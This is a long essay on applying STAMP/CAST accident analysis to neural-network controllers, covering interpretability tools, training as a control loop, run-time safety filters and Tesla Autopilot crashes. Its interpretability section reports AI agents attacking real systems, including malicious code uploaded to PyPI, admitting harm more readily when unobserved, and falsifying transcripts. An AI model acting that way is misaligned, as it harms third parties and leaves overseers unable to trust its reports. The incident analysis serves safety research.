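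Nearly every accident breaks some assumption, and hindsight makes that assumption easy to find. But the designers of a neural network may never have considered the matter, in which case the analyst is inventing an assumption for them. Even in the Moerdijk analysis, Leveson could only surmise some of the reasons for poor decisions because the investigators had not asked the people who made them.

### Reading the network's internal activity

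Interpretability research studies what the activity inside a network represents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely. One reason is a growing need for forensic work on incidents, which he says often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Complete explanations have proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate internal activity into text are doing better, and Anthropic bases some of its monitors on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

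One of these translation tools, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts. One writes a description of the network's activity at a particular point, and the other tries to rebuild that activity from the description alone. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused this. This is close to what a CAST analyst would want, because the analyst could then make a specific recommendation, such as removing or correcting those data.

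But training rewards the tool for descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, and a description can do that without being true. A signal can also be real but have no influence on the action. So before relying on a description, an analyst should have independent evidence, preferably from changing the supposed belief in an experiment and observing what the model does.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an inquiry into four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems while attempting hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July, the company had said that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation, because they regularly wrote this in their reasoning. In CAST terms, such a belief is a wrong process model caused by poor feedback, and the natural fix is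 to give Claude accurate information about where it is.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it had been too confident in July, because its only evidence for the models' beliefs was their own statements. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Researchers edited the evidence in front of the model and restarted it from points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the same outputs came from a real system when shown them one at a time without the earlier context.

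The other methods gave weaker evidence. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies. Analysis of its internal activity "weakly suggested" that some of its statements did not match its internal state. Most of the evidence against the July explanation therefore comes from using edited transcripts to infer the model's beliefs from its behaviour.

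Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often, so clearer information about authorisation would probably have helped. For Mythos 5, clearer information about the surroundings would have done little unless it amounted to proof. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

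Nobody can run such experiments without the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) observes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

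Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A company that wants to explain accidents therefore has to keep the exact version of each model, along with its inputs and settings.

Image classifiers may be easier to interpret than language models acting over many hours. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an early image network. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, an analyst could find out what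 each neuron in a classifier responds to, but would still have to show which neurons produced the wrong label.

### A forklift accident, analysed in five ways

The choice of approach affects who has to change what. In this invented example, a driverless warehouse forklift uses a neural network to label the objects its camera sees. A planning program written by engineers keeps the forklift 2 metres from anything labelled "person" and 30 centimetres from anything labelled "cone". A worker in an orange jacket crouches to cut the wrapping off a pallet. The network scores the worker 0.55 for "cone" and 0.40 for "person", so the forklift passes 30 centimetres away. The worker shifts position, and a wheel crushes the worker's foot.

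| Approach | What the analyst finds | Recommendation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the belief from behaviour | In tests with dummies, the network mislabels crouching figures in orange | Keep the forklift out of aisles where people work near the floor until it passes the tests | Dummies don't move, so the network may treat real people differently |
| Treat the network as a sensor | The planner had no other way to detect people | Add a laser scanner that stops the forklift for anything in its path | The scanner may also miss low shapes, and the network's errors are not random |
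| Split perception from decision | The planner used only the highest-scoring label and discarded the 0.40 for "person" | Keep 2 metres from anything that has a substantial score for "person" | A score of 0.40 may not mean a 40 per cent chance, and frequent stops may lead staff to override the rule |
| Examine the designers' assumptions | The supplier tested only with people standing or walking; the warehouse later began unwrapping pallets on the floor | Make the warehouse report changes in how people work, and name someone at the supplier to act on the reports | The assumption stands out only because of the accident |
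| Read internal activity | A signal for orange plastic drives the label, and suppressing it changes the answer to "person" | Add training images of people in orange, then repeat the test | The finding may apply only to this image |

These recommendations go to five groups: the warehouse's managers, the forklift's hardware engineers, the planner's programmers, the people who handle contracts and site changes, and the team that trains the network. A new version of the network next year could make the dummy tests and the signal for orange plastic out of date, but the scanner, the planner's rule and the reporting of changes would still be useful.

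An investigator with limited time should probably begin with the log and the test plan, which are quick to examine. The 0.40 shows that the system had some evidence of a person and discarded it, and an engineer can fix that without knowing why the network scored "cone" higher. Interpretability work would be worth the effort if the planner's rule stopped the forklift so often that the warehouse could not use it, because a better network would then be the only remedy left.

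If one network had steered directly from the camera image, there would have been no scores to log, and the row about perception and decision would contain only a proposal for a different design.

### How STPA studies draw neural and self-adaptive controllers

Engineers who have to approve a neural network before any accident face the same problem, and some surround the network with controllers they can read. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. They describe their study as the first STPA of a neural network controller bounded by a run-time safety filter, a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the aircraft.

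The filter is meant to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a permitted area. It chooses the safe command closest to the one that the network proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

u_desired is the network's command, u is the command that the filter sends, and x is the state of the aircraft. h is the safety margin, which is positive inside the set of safe states and zero at its edge, and ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u. α increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The condition therefore allows the margin to shrink quickly while it is large, but not to shrink at all at the edge. Each constraint has its own condition of this kind.

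The margin h has to account for speed as well as distance, because a wingman that is at exactly the minimum distance from its leader and closing fast can no longer avoid breaking the limit.

Hobbs and colleagues backed up the filter with an envelope monitor, which switches off the experimental controls if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions, and a human safety pilot, who can take over at any time. If this aircraft crashed, a CAST analyst could ask what margin the filter had calculated and what position data it had used, and both questions would have definite answers. The network could stay largely opaque because other controllers were responsible for enforcing the safety constraints.

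A filter works only for constraints that somebody can write as a formula. Distance between aircraft is one of these, but no similar formula measures how much a patient needs care. A filter also covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, a criticism Senczyszyn and colleagues make of such protections in general. Hobbs and colleagues kept the filter completely independent of the network, but it still needs data about both aircraft. If the filter and the network took their data from the same faulty source, they could both be wrong at once.

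*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary products that contain machine learning. The controllers include technical safeguards, such as checks on a model's output, and human oversight, such as monitoring and training. Each constraint the designers decide to address should have at least one controller. Safeguards can also cause harm, for instance when an output check suppresses a correct answer, so the analyst examines them like any other controller.

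Some systems change their own behaviour while running. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides such a system into a managed part that does the work and a managing part that adjusts it. For example, the managing part might retune a car's brake controller and make it brake less effectively than the road requires. Earlier hazard analyses concentrated on the managed part, but a wrong adjustment can result from an error in the managing part's process model of the road.

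The managing part has components that monitor, analyse, plan and carry out changes, and all of them use a common store of information called the Knowledge repository. Diemert and Weber treat this repository as a shared process model. They also sort adaptations into four types by what makes them safe:

- **Type 0** adaptations don't affect any safety-critical function.
- **Type I** adaptations come from a fixed set that designers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
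- **Type II** adaptations also come from a fixed set, but each is safe only in certain conditions, which the system has to check first.
- **Type III** adaptations have no set that designers could show to be safe in advance, so the system has to assess each one while running.

An accident analyst can use the types to decide where to look first. After a Type I accident, the first thing to check is the designers' proof. After a Type II accident, the fault may lie in the system's check of the conditions, and the repository should show what that check relied on. Most neural networks in products do not adjust themselves in this way. Their developers retrain and replace them, so the managing part is largely a team of people. An analyst can investigate what those people believed through interviews and documents.

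All of these are STPA studies, so they show how to draw a learned controller before an accident, but not whether the drawing would explain one. Researchers also disagree about how much to expect of STAMP. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) finds the theory useful for describing how people might lose control of AI, but does not compare it with other frameworks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems at all. It also warns that a more detailed model increases the risk that people will assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis. A box marked "process model" inside a neural network could easily have this effect, because the diagram looks complete even if nobody knows what belongs in the box.

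### Whether "belief" is only a metaphor

A sceptic could say that attributing beliefs to a network explains nothing because it rules nothing out. For any unsafe action, an analyst can name a belief that would have made it sensible. The forklift passed close to a worker, so it "believed" that the worker was a cone. If it had hit a wall, it would have "believed" that the aisle was clear. CAST may encourage this habit, since analysts look for why each action seemed reasonable to the controller that took it.

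A defender of CAST can reply that the method does not need the belief, only the unenforced constraint and the missing feedback. In the forklift case, nothing kept the machine away from people when the label was wrong, and the supplier never learned that the work had changed. Those two facts justify the scanner and the reporting of site changes, whatever happened inside the network. Anthropic similarly believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

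This reply is right about the controls around a model, but it doesn't help with repairing the model itself. Anthropic also wants Claude to behave well when other protections fail. Achieving that depends on knowing whether a model attacked because it misjudged its situation or because it was willing to attack anyway. Missing feedback explains only the misjudgement.

The objection is also much weaker when an analyst states the belief in a form that predicts something. If the July explanation were right, clearer evidence that the systems were real would have made Mythos 5 stop, but it mostly didn't. If Opus 4.7 thought its attack was within scope, clues to the contrary should have reduced the attacks, and they did. A claim about belief can therefore fail a test, and one that passes describes how a controller's actions depend on what it takes to be true. Leveson's definition requires nothing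 more, so an accident analyst doesn't need to settle whether a machine really believes anything.

Human mental models need similar treatment. An interviewer can ask a clinician what a black figure on a screen seemed to mean, but memory is unreliable and people have reasons to protect themselves. Investigators therefore compare the clinician's answer with what the screen displayed and with what colleagues did when they saw it.

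Nobody can run the test if the company has deleted the model or never saved its inputs. The analyst can then record whatever input and output are known, write "not established" under process model, and go on to analyse the role of the people who set the constraints. The missing model is also a finding, because somebody at the company decided how long to keep it.

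## Where training data and the training process belong in the control structure

A neural network's behaviour results from how its developers trained it, so an accident analyst usually has to investigate the training too. Where the training belongs in the diagram is less obvious. In the hospital case, Walsh and Schulker drew the machine-learning engineers as a controller and wrote "Training" and "Historic claims" beside the arrows. Another analyst might have given the data or the training program its own box. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists what counts as a controller among the judgements on which analysts with the same sources would plausibly differ. This choice matters because CAST assigns responsibilities and addresses recommendations to controllers.

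### Data, training programs and people

By STAMP's definitions, a training dataset is not a controller, however much it influences the result. It issues no commands, and it changes in response to events on the road only if somebody edits it. The airport chart that misled the crew in the Comair crash was not a controller either, and the analyst investigated its publisher.

The simplest option is to draw the training data as an input that shapes the learned controller's control algorithm. This is accurate and leads to findings such as "the training data contained too few pedestrians". But an input has no responsibilities, so the analyst still has to find out who chose the data.

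A dataset can also be a controlled process. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, one of them a Dutch system under development to warn of sepsis in premature babies. In its control structure, the collected dataset is the controlled process, and the data collection team, the data processing team and the hospital's database manager are the controllers. One potential unsafe control action was the processing team choosing the wrong clinical variables.

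There is a stronger case for treating the training program as a controller, because it changes a model in response to measured errors. In their STPA of self-adaptive systems, Diemert and Weber treat components that adjust other controllers as controllers in their own right. In their water heater example, one piece of software sets the gains of the heater's controller, which are the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts. Training does much the same to a network's weights, although it usually finishes before the product goes into use.

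Finally, the analyst can reserve the controller boxes for people and treat training as how they act. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, did this for software at the Aerospace Corporation that searches managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers. In their tuning loop, the controller is the developer, who sends out tuning criteria, gets training results back, and compares the false alarm rate achieved with the rate required. Tuning is not complete until the model meets an exit criterion, which enforces the constraint.

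Another of their loops begins before any training data exist. Managers might leave bad news out of their reports, and no model could find it if they did. The controller is the chief engineer's office, which gives managers guidance and training and receives feedback in the form of the number and source of the negative items they report. An analyst who had drawn the reports only as "data" might have missed this loop.

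### The training update as a control loop

Most neural networks learn by repeating a small adjustment. In its basic form, the adjustment is:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, which include its weights. f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer for training example xᵢ, and yᵢ is the answer that the label gives. ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the two, and L, the loss in the machine-learning sense, is the average penalty over N examples. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. η sets the length of the step.

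In STAMP terms, the parameters are the controlled process, the update is the control action, and the measured loss and its gradient are the feedback. The data and the objective together work rather like a sensor, because the training program receives feedback only about the errors they reveal.

Training, however long, does not enforce a safety constraint that is missing from the objective. Tests before release can still enforce it, since somebody can refuse to release a model that fails them. If the constraint is missing from the tests as well, nothing in the development process enforces it. The model might still happen to satisfy it, because networks often handle cases they never saw in training.

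The delivery drone in Senczyszyn and colleagues' study shows how a good score can coexist with a broken constraint. In 20 runs past a single tree without wind, the drone avoided the tree every time, which gave it a success rate of 100 per cent. It also came closer than the permitted 0.25 metres. To measure this behaviour, the researchers used a penalty that grew as the drone approached the obstacle:

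penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

Here d is the measured distance from the drone to the tree, in metres. A drone 20 centimetres from the tree scores −1, and one touching it scores −5. The researchers then changed the training reward to penalise close passes. The original reward already included basic safety constraints, so including safety in the objective was not enough.

Adding a penalty may not be enough either, because a drone that gains more from a shorter route than it loses from the penalty for flying too close will learn to fly too close. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report whether the retrained drone kept its distance. An analyst should look for a separate test of the constraint, with a limit that high scores on other measures cannot offset.

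### Two pedestrians in 10,000 frames

Suppose a carmaker tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 camera frames, only 2 of which show a pedestrian away from a crossing. The detector misses both and gets every other frame right, so its accuracy is 99.98 per cent. If the company releases any version that scores above 99.9 per cent, it will release this one, even though the detector missed every pedestrian who was away from a crossing.

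The training data probably have a similar mix. Rare frames can affect training more than they affect accuracy, because many objectives penalise confident mistakes heavily. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This penalty is about 0.01 for a frame where that probability was 99 per cent, and about 5 for a missed pedestrian where it was 0.7 per cent. With 9,998 frames of the first kind and 2 of the second, the missed pedestrians contribute about 10 of a total penalty of 110.

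The training program could remove most of that loss of 10 by training the model to recognise pedestrians anywhere on the road. It could also reduce the loss on each ordinary frame from 0.01 to 0.009, or make the model memorise the two images. All three changes lower the total loss by about the same amount, but only the first protects pedestrians.

Scoring these pedestrians separately is an obvious improvement, but two frames are far too few for it. Even if the detector found the pedestrians in both, its true miss rate could be as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 independent frames with no misses. Consecutive frames of one person crossing a road are not independent, and copying the two existing frames would add no information. Collecting a few hundred new scenes costs money, so the analyst needs to find out who controls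 that budget.

Written requirements can also conflict. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which sets out the safety argument for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, gives the learned component two requirements. The component must detect pedestrians satisfactorily in normal use, and it must reject inputs that do not resemble its training data, so that the car does not brake unnecessarily. If the training data contained almost no pedestrians away from crossings, the second requirement could lead the system to ignore such pedestrians.

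### Slow loops and fast loops

The carmaker in this example has at least three loops, which run at different speeds:

| | Training update | Release | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Training program | Release manager | Detector and braking software |
| Controlled process | The model's parameters | The version installed in cars | The moving car |
| Control action | Adjust the parameters | Approve, refuse or withdraw a version | Brake or do not brake |
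| Feedback | Loss on training examples | Test results and reports from the road | Camera images and speed |
| Typical cycle | Seconds or less | Weeks or months | A fraction of a second |

Each training update is quick, but it affects driving only once it is included in a release. Training and release therefore form a slow loop around the fast loop of driving. *Controllable AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for generative models, between control applied to a model's weights and a feedback controller that corrects the model while it runs, without retraining.

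After an accident, the analyst has to ask why the slow loop produced the fault and why the fast loop did not contain it. The answers can lead to different repairs. The drone's success rate at avoiding a tree fell from 100 per cent in still air to 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe only in winds up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those in its training. They also added training stages with progressively stronger wind. An operator can apply the wind limit the same day, while retraining takes longer and may not work.

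The slow loop can also fail after a good release. Streets change while the detector's parameters stay fixed, which engineers call drift. A city might allow electric scooters, or remove the painted crossings from a shopping street. If the team repeats its old test, the result is still 99.98 per cent, because neither the detector nor the test frames have changed. Crombie and Byrne recommend monitoring both the model's inputs and its results while it is in use. For the detector, this could mean tracking how often drivers brake for something the software did not report.

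Retraining on new data does not necessarily help, because the system may influence which data are collected. Suppose the cars upload a frame only when the detector reports a pedestrian. The missed pedestrians never reach the training team, so each new version learns from pedestrians the previous one already detected. Retraining created this kind of feedback loop in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and chatbots trained on user ratings can have a related problem. The carmaker could break the loop by having the cars also upload random frames and frames from just before a driver braked unexpectedly.

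A better model can create a hazard too. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found a recurring class of scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpaced the existing safeguards. Suppose the programmers of the warehouse forklift in the previous section set its planner to keep 2 metres from anything that scores above 0.35 for "person". A retrained network could be more accurate overall and yet give a crouching worker 0.30. The release manager would need to test the network and the planner together, even if only the network had changed.

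Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw a version. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a typical AI developer, based on companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents. The description includes a named controller who could expand a model's deployment but none who could reduce it. The paper acknowledges that companies may have such a person and not disclose it. An investigator with access to the company could find out by asking who would have decided to withdraw the version.

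### When a supplier runs the slow loop

The organisation that uses a model often did not train it. The Aerospace Corporation adapted XLNet, an openly available language model, using its own labelled reports. It could control that later training but not the original training. Crombie and Byrne identified malicious code hidden in a model from outside as one of the hazards. They proposed a security requirement for acquiring models, a scan of the model and monitoring while it is in use. The user can do all of these without the supplier's help.

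A customer can influence a commercial supplier more easily than the publisher of an open model, because a contract can specify tests, notice of new versions and a duty to investigate reported errors. In the control structure, the customer's control actions go through the contract, and the supplier's reports are feedback. An openly published model may come with no contract and nobody obliged to respond to the user. The user can still choose another model, test the current one and refuse updates.

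Feedback can also be missing between teams that work on the same product. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon observe that model developers often use datasets that other people collected and processed at another time, and that the two groups have no way to exchange what they learn. An analyst who finds such a gap should include the people who made the dataset in the control structure, even if they work elsewhere. Otherwise the analyst will recommend that the developers "check the data", when they may have no way to know what is missing from it.

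### What the life-cycle extensions of STPA added

Analysts have usually left out the slow loop. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. In 29 of them, the control loops covered only operation. More recently, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* also covered only operation and left systems that modify their own training for later work.

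Qi and colleagues proposed an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data or a simulated environment, training, evaluation and deployment. It also divides the model into its layers. They tried it on an emergency-braking system that uses reinforcement learning, and compared the result with an earlier STPA of emergency braking. With either approach, an analyst can identify the failure to send the correct braking signal. With DeepSTPA, they also traced possible causes to developers who wrote an incomplete reward function or chose the wrong hyperparameters (settings such as the step size η).

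These additions are useful because a developer can change a reward function, but "incomplete reward function design" is still too vague to act on. In the form that Thomas uses, it might read "Developer provides a reward function with no penalty for late braking when a pedestrian is away from a crossing," which suggests a test.

The layer-by-layer analysis is less convincing. One finding is that a layer may scan the image too coarsely and lose detail, which an engineer could check. Another is that the network may misjudge the value of an action. The proposed remedies are more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, replaying past experience, and extra reward signals. These are standard advice for reinforcement learning, and a team could follow them all without testing the pedestrian case.

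Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes and ordinary STPA "partial", but they rated DeepSTPA "high" for time, cost and difficulty and ordinary STPA "low". They were judging their own method, and they did not measure the hours spent or check the findings against real accidents. They also acknowledge that a method that models more control actions will find more unsafe ones. Still, the comparison shows that an analysis that covers only operation cannot identify a developer's unsafe action, because the developer is not in the diagram.

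Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) studied an earlier stage in *Beyond the ML Model*, the preparation of training data for a text-to-image model. They interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such models and held workshops with 15 artists. Their control structure has a responsible-AI team, a product team and an automated data filter. They derived 22 potentially unsafe control actions from four of the control actions in that structure.

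They also analysed the same stage with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method for working out how each step of a process could fail. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. FMEA concentrated on the filters, but STPA also revealed problems between the teams. For example, the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

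Each of these analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, so modelling one stage of the training pipeline need not be a huge project. But the researchers were not experienced safety engineers, and they based the diagram on interviews and public documents about a typical product. The late requirements are a plausible hazard, but the researchers did not observe them at a company.

### Recommendations that somebody can carry out

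If a car using the carmaker's detector hits a pedestrian, an analyst who treats the data as the cause will probably recommend "more representative data". This is reasonable but doesn't specify which data, how much or who should get them. An analyst who stops at the training program will recommend a different objective, which is more precise but still leaves out the people who attend meetings, accept deadlines and ask for money.

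Recommendations are easiest to carry out when the controllers are people and organisations and the analyst uses the training loop to explain what their decisions did. For the pedestrian accident, they could be:

- The head of perception writes a constraint for pedestrians away from crossings and reports its score separately.
- The data supplier delivers at least 300 independent test scenes, and more for training, with the carmaker's budget holder approving the cost.
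- The release manager refuses any version that misses the limit, and has the authority to withdraw one already in use.
- The fleet team uploads frames from unexpected braking and sends the training team a monthly count of missed pedestrians.

This approach can make engineers seem to have had more control over the result than they did. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. Training is an unreliable means of control, so engineers need good feedback about what it has produced. Their choices may also have been reasonable. For example, a team that worked on average accuracy was doing its job if that was the only measure in the company's release rule.

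Some training software should have its own controller box. A company might let a program collect new data, retrain the model, test it and install it without anyone's approval. The program then has authority over which model runs in the company's cars, and the analyst should examine its feedback and limits as for any other controller. The same applies to an AI agent that can change its own training or evaluation code. In both cases, the analyst still needs to put a person or organisation above the software, because somebody gave it that authority and can take it away.

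The hospital risk score, which used cost as a proxy for need, shows why it matters who owns the training process. If the engineers worked for a supplier, the hospital itself could not have changed the target. But its administrators could have made a different target a condition of purchase, and its doctors could have tested the scores against patients' records before anyone used them.

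## Tesla Autopilot crashes and the supervising driver

Tesla's Autopilot steers to keep a car in its lane, and brakes and accelerates to suit the traffic ahead. The driver has to supervise it, watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary. SAE International, an engineering body, puts this arrangement at Level 2 on its scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. In two fatal crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, neither Autopilot nor the driver responded to an obstacle in plain view.

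### Williston and Mountain View

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, on a divided highway with a 65 mph limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) includes data from a 41-minute trip, with Autopilot on for 37 minutes. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed with a chime six times. The driver's last input was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but neither driver braked, and the car did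 not brake automatically.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, drove into the wedge of road between the main lanes and an exit. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it was travelling at 70.8 mph when it hit a crash attenuator, a device that crumples to soften a collision with the concrete behind it. The attenuator had collapsed in an earlier crash and no longer worked. Tesla, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), said the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view, and that the car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. Early NTSB findings showed the car was speeding up when it hit.

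### CASCAD, a version of CAST for automated driving

Stéphanie Alvarez used the Williston crash as the example in her doctoral thesis, *Safety benefit assessment, vehicle trial safety and crash analysis of automated driving*. She argues that the usual concepts of road safety may not suit the interactions that automation creates, from the car up to the people who regulate it. Her method, CASCAD, starts from CAST and adds elements of existing methods for analysing road crashes, plus new guidance for automated driving.

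Adapting CAST for road crashes makes sense because they raise questions about sight lines and right of way, for which CAST has no ready-made prompts. But Alvarez illustrated CASCAD on one crash, using the available information. This shows that an analyst can apply the method, but not that it finds more than ordinary CAST would.

Hers appears to be the only published CAST-based analysis of an Autopilot crash. Other researchers have examined the Williston crash with other methods. In *One of the First Fatalities of a Self-Driving Car*, for instance, Ergin (2022) used root cause analysis, the approach Leveson criticises.

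The table below illustrates the third step of CAST by applying it to both crashes, using the NTSB's findings rather than Alvarez's. The hazard was a car heading for an obstacle that neither a person nor the machine was watching for. The matching constraint is that whenever Autopilot is on, the machine or an attentive person must detect any obstacle in the car's path and respond in time.

| Controller | Constraint it had to enforce | Feedback it lacked | Process model |
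|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Avoid obstacles, and drive only with an attentive driver | Detection of the obstacle; any measure of where the driver was looking | No vehicle ahead (Williston); a touch on the wheel counts as attention |
| Driver | Watch the road and take over in time | Any warning of the obstacle | Probably that Autopilot could cope with this road |
| Tesla | Keep Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for | A reliable measure of drivers' attention | Probably that alerts and the manual would keep drivers engaged |
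| Highway agency (Mountain View) | Keep a working attenuator in front of the concrete | A report of the damage | Not established |
| Federal regulator | Keep unreasonably dangerous cars off the road | Miles driven with automation on; crash data it could read without the manufacturer | A system that performs as designed has no defect |

### What Autopilot could detect

The Williston data show part of Autopilot's process model directly. For the last 95 seconds before the crash, the cruise control recorded no vehicle ahead, so it held the speed the driver had set. Tesla had designed the emergency braking to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane. With cruise control on, it could also respond to an object it could not classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected the object.

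*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Tesla's first explanation, that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. This attributes the crash to the lighting, but the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck at all. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was meant for crossing traffic. The requirement to handle crossing traffic was therefore missing, regardless of whether the software detected the truck.

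Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, suggests two ways to supply the missing constraint. Engineers could make crossing trucks detectable, or the manufacturer could confine the system to places where its errors do no harm. More sensitive detection may also make the system brake when nothing is there. NHTSA spent four years evaluating 695,000 Teslas for unexpected braking. It closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

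In 2016, Tesla could have confined Autopilot to motorways and other limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic. The owner's manual warned that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla left it to the driver to follow that restriction. The car's software already had data on road types and used them to limit speed (to 90 mph on the road where the crash happened), but not to switch Autopilot off. Earlier in the trip, the driver had spent almost 29 minutes with the cruise speed set at 70 mph on a two-lane road with no central divider.

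### Why steering torque is poor feedback about attention

Autopilot used torque, the twisting force that hands apply to the steering wheel, to judge whether the driver was paying attention. The weight of resting hands is enough to register. Driving is mainly a visual task, but torque doesn't show where the driver is looking. The system therefore passes a driver who has one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other, and fails one who watches the road closely with both hands in their lap. The NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement.

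The Williston trip shows how such a loop can appear to work. The car detected the driver's hands seven times, for an average of less than four seconds, and the warnings never reached the second, louder chime. The driver had responded every time by the software's measure. He had learned, or at least could have learned, that a brief touch would silence the alert.

The loop was also slow. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, depending on conditions. The longest hands-off period between alerts was nearly six minutes, long enough for a car at 74 mph to travel about seven miles.

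In September 2016, Tesla shortened the wait before the first alert on roads its software classed as preferred. Above 45 mph, the alert now came after three minutes if the car was following another vehicle, or two if it was not. A driver who received three warnings lost automated steering for an hour or until restarting the car. This removed the old design's greatest weakness, that a driver could restart the sequence of warnings indefinitely.

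Autopilot's hands-on-wheel alerts did not prevent the Mountain View crash. The driver received two visual alerts and one audible alert, all well before the crash, according to *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a critique of the NTSB's findings by the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF). CIEHF gives the threshold for an alert as three minutes. When the car hit the barrier, it had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds. Even a new United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, which the NTSB cited as a stricter approach, required a first warning only after 15 seconds. An alert after five seconds would sound so often that drivers would probably stop noticing it, a problem CIEHF calls alarm fatigue.

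Catching the driver's attention may not be enough either. CIEHF cites research in which people drove worse for up to 40 seconds after taking over from automation, and the Mountain View driver had about five seconds to react.

Cameras aimed at the driver offer more direct feedback. By 2017, Cadillac had announced a system that tracked head position, and Toyota was using eye tracking in some Lexus cars. A driver can still look at a truck without noticing it, so these measures are also proxies for attention, though much closer ones. CIEHF knew of no published evidence that any of the systems kept drivers watching the road in ordinary traffic. It nevertheless argues that a Level 2 car should not operate without a proven monitor, because nobody would be checking that the driver was doing their part of a shared task.

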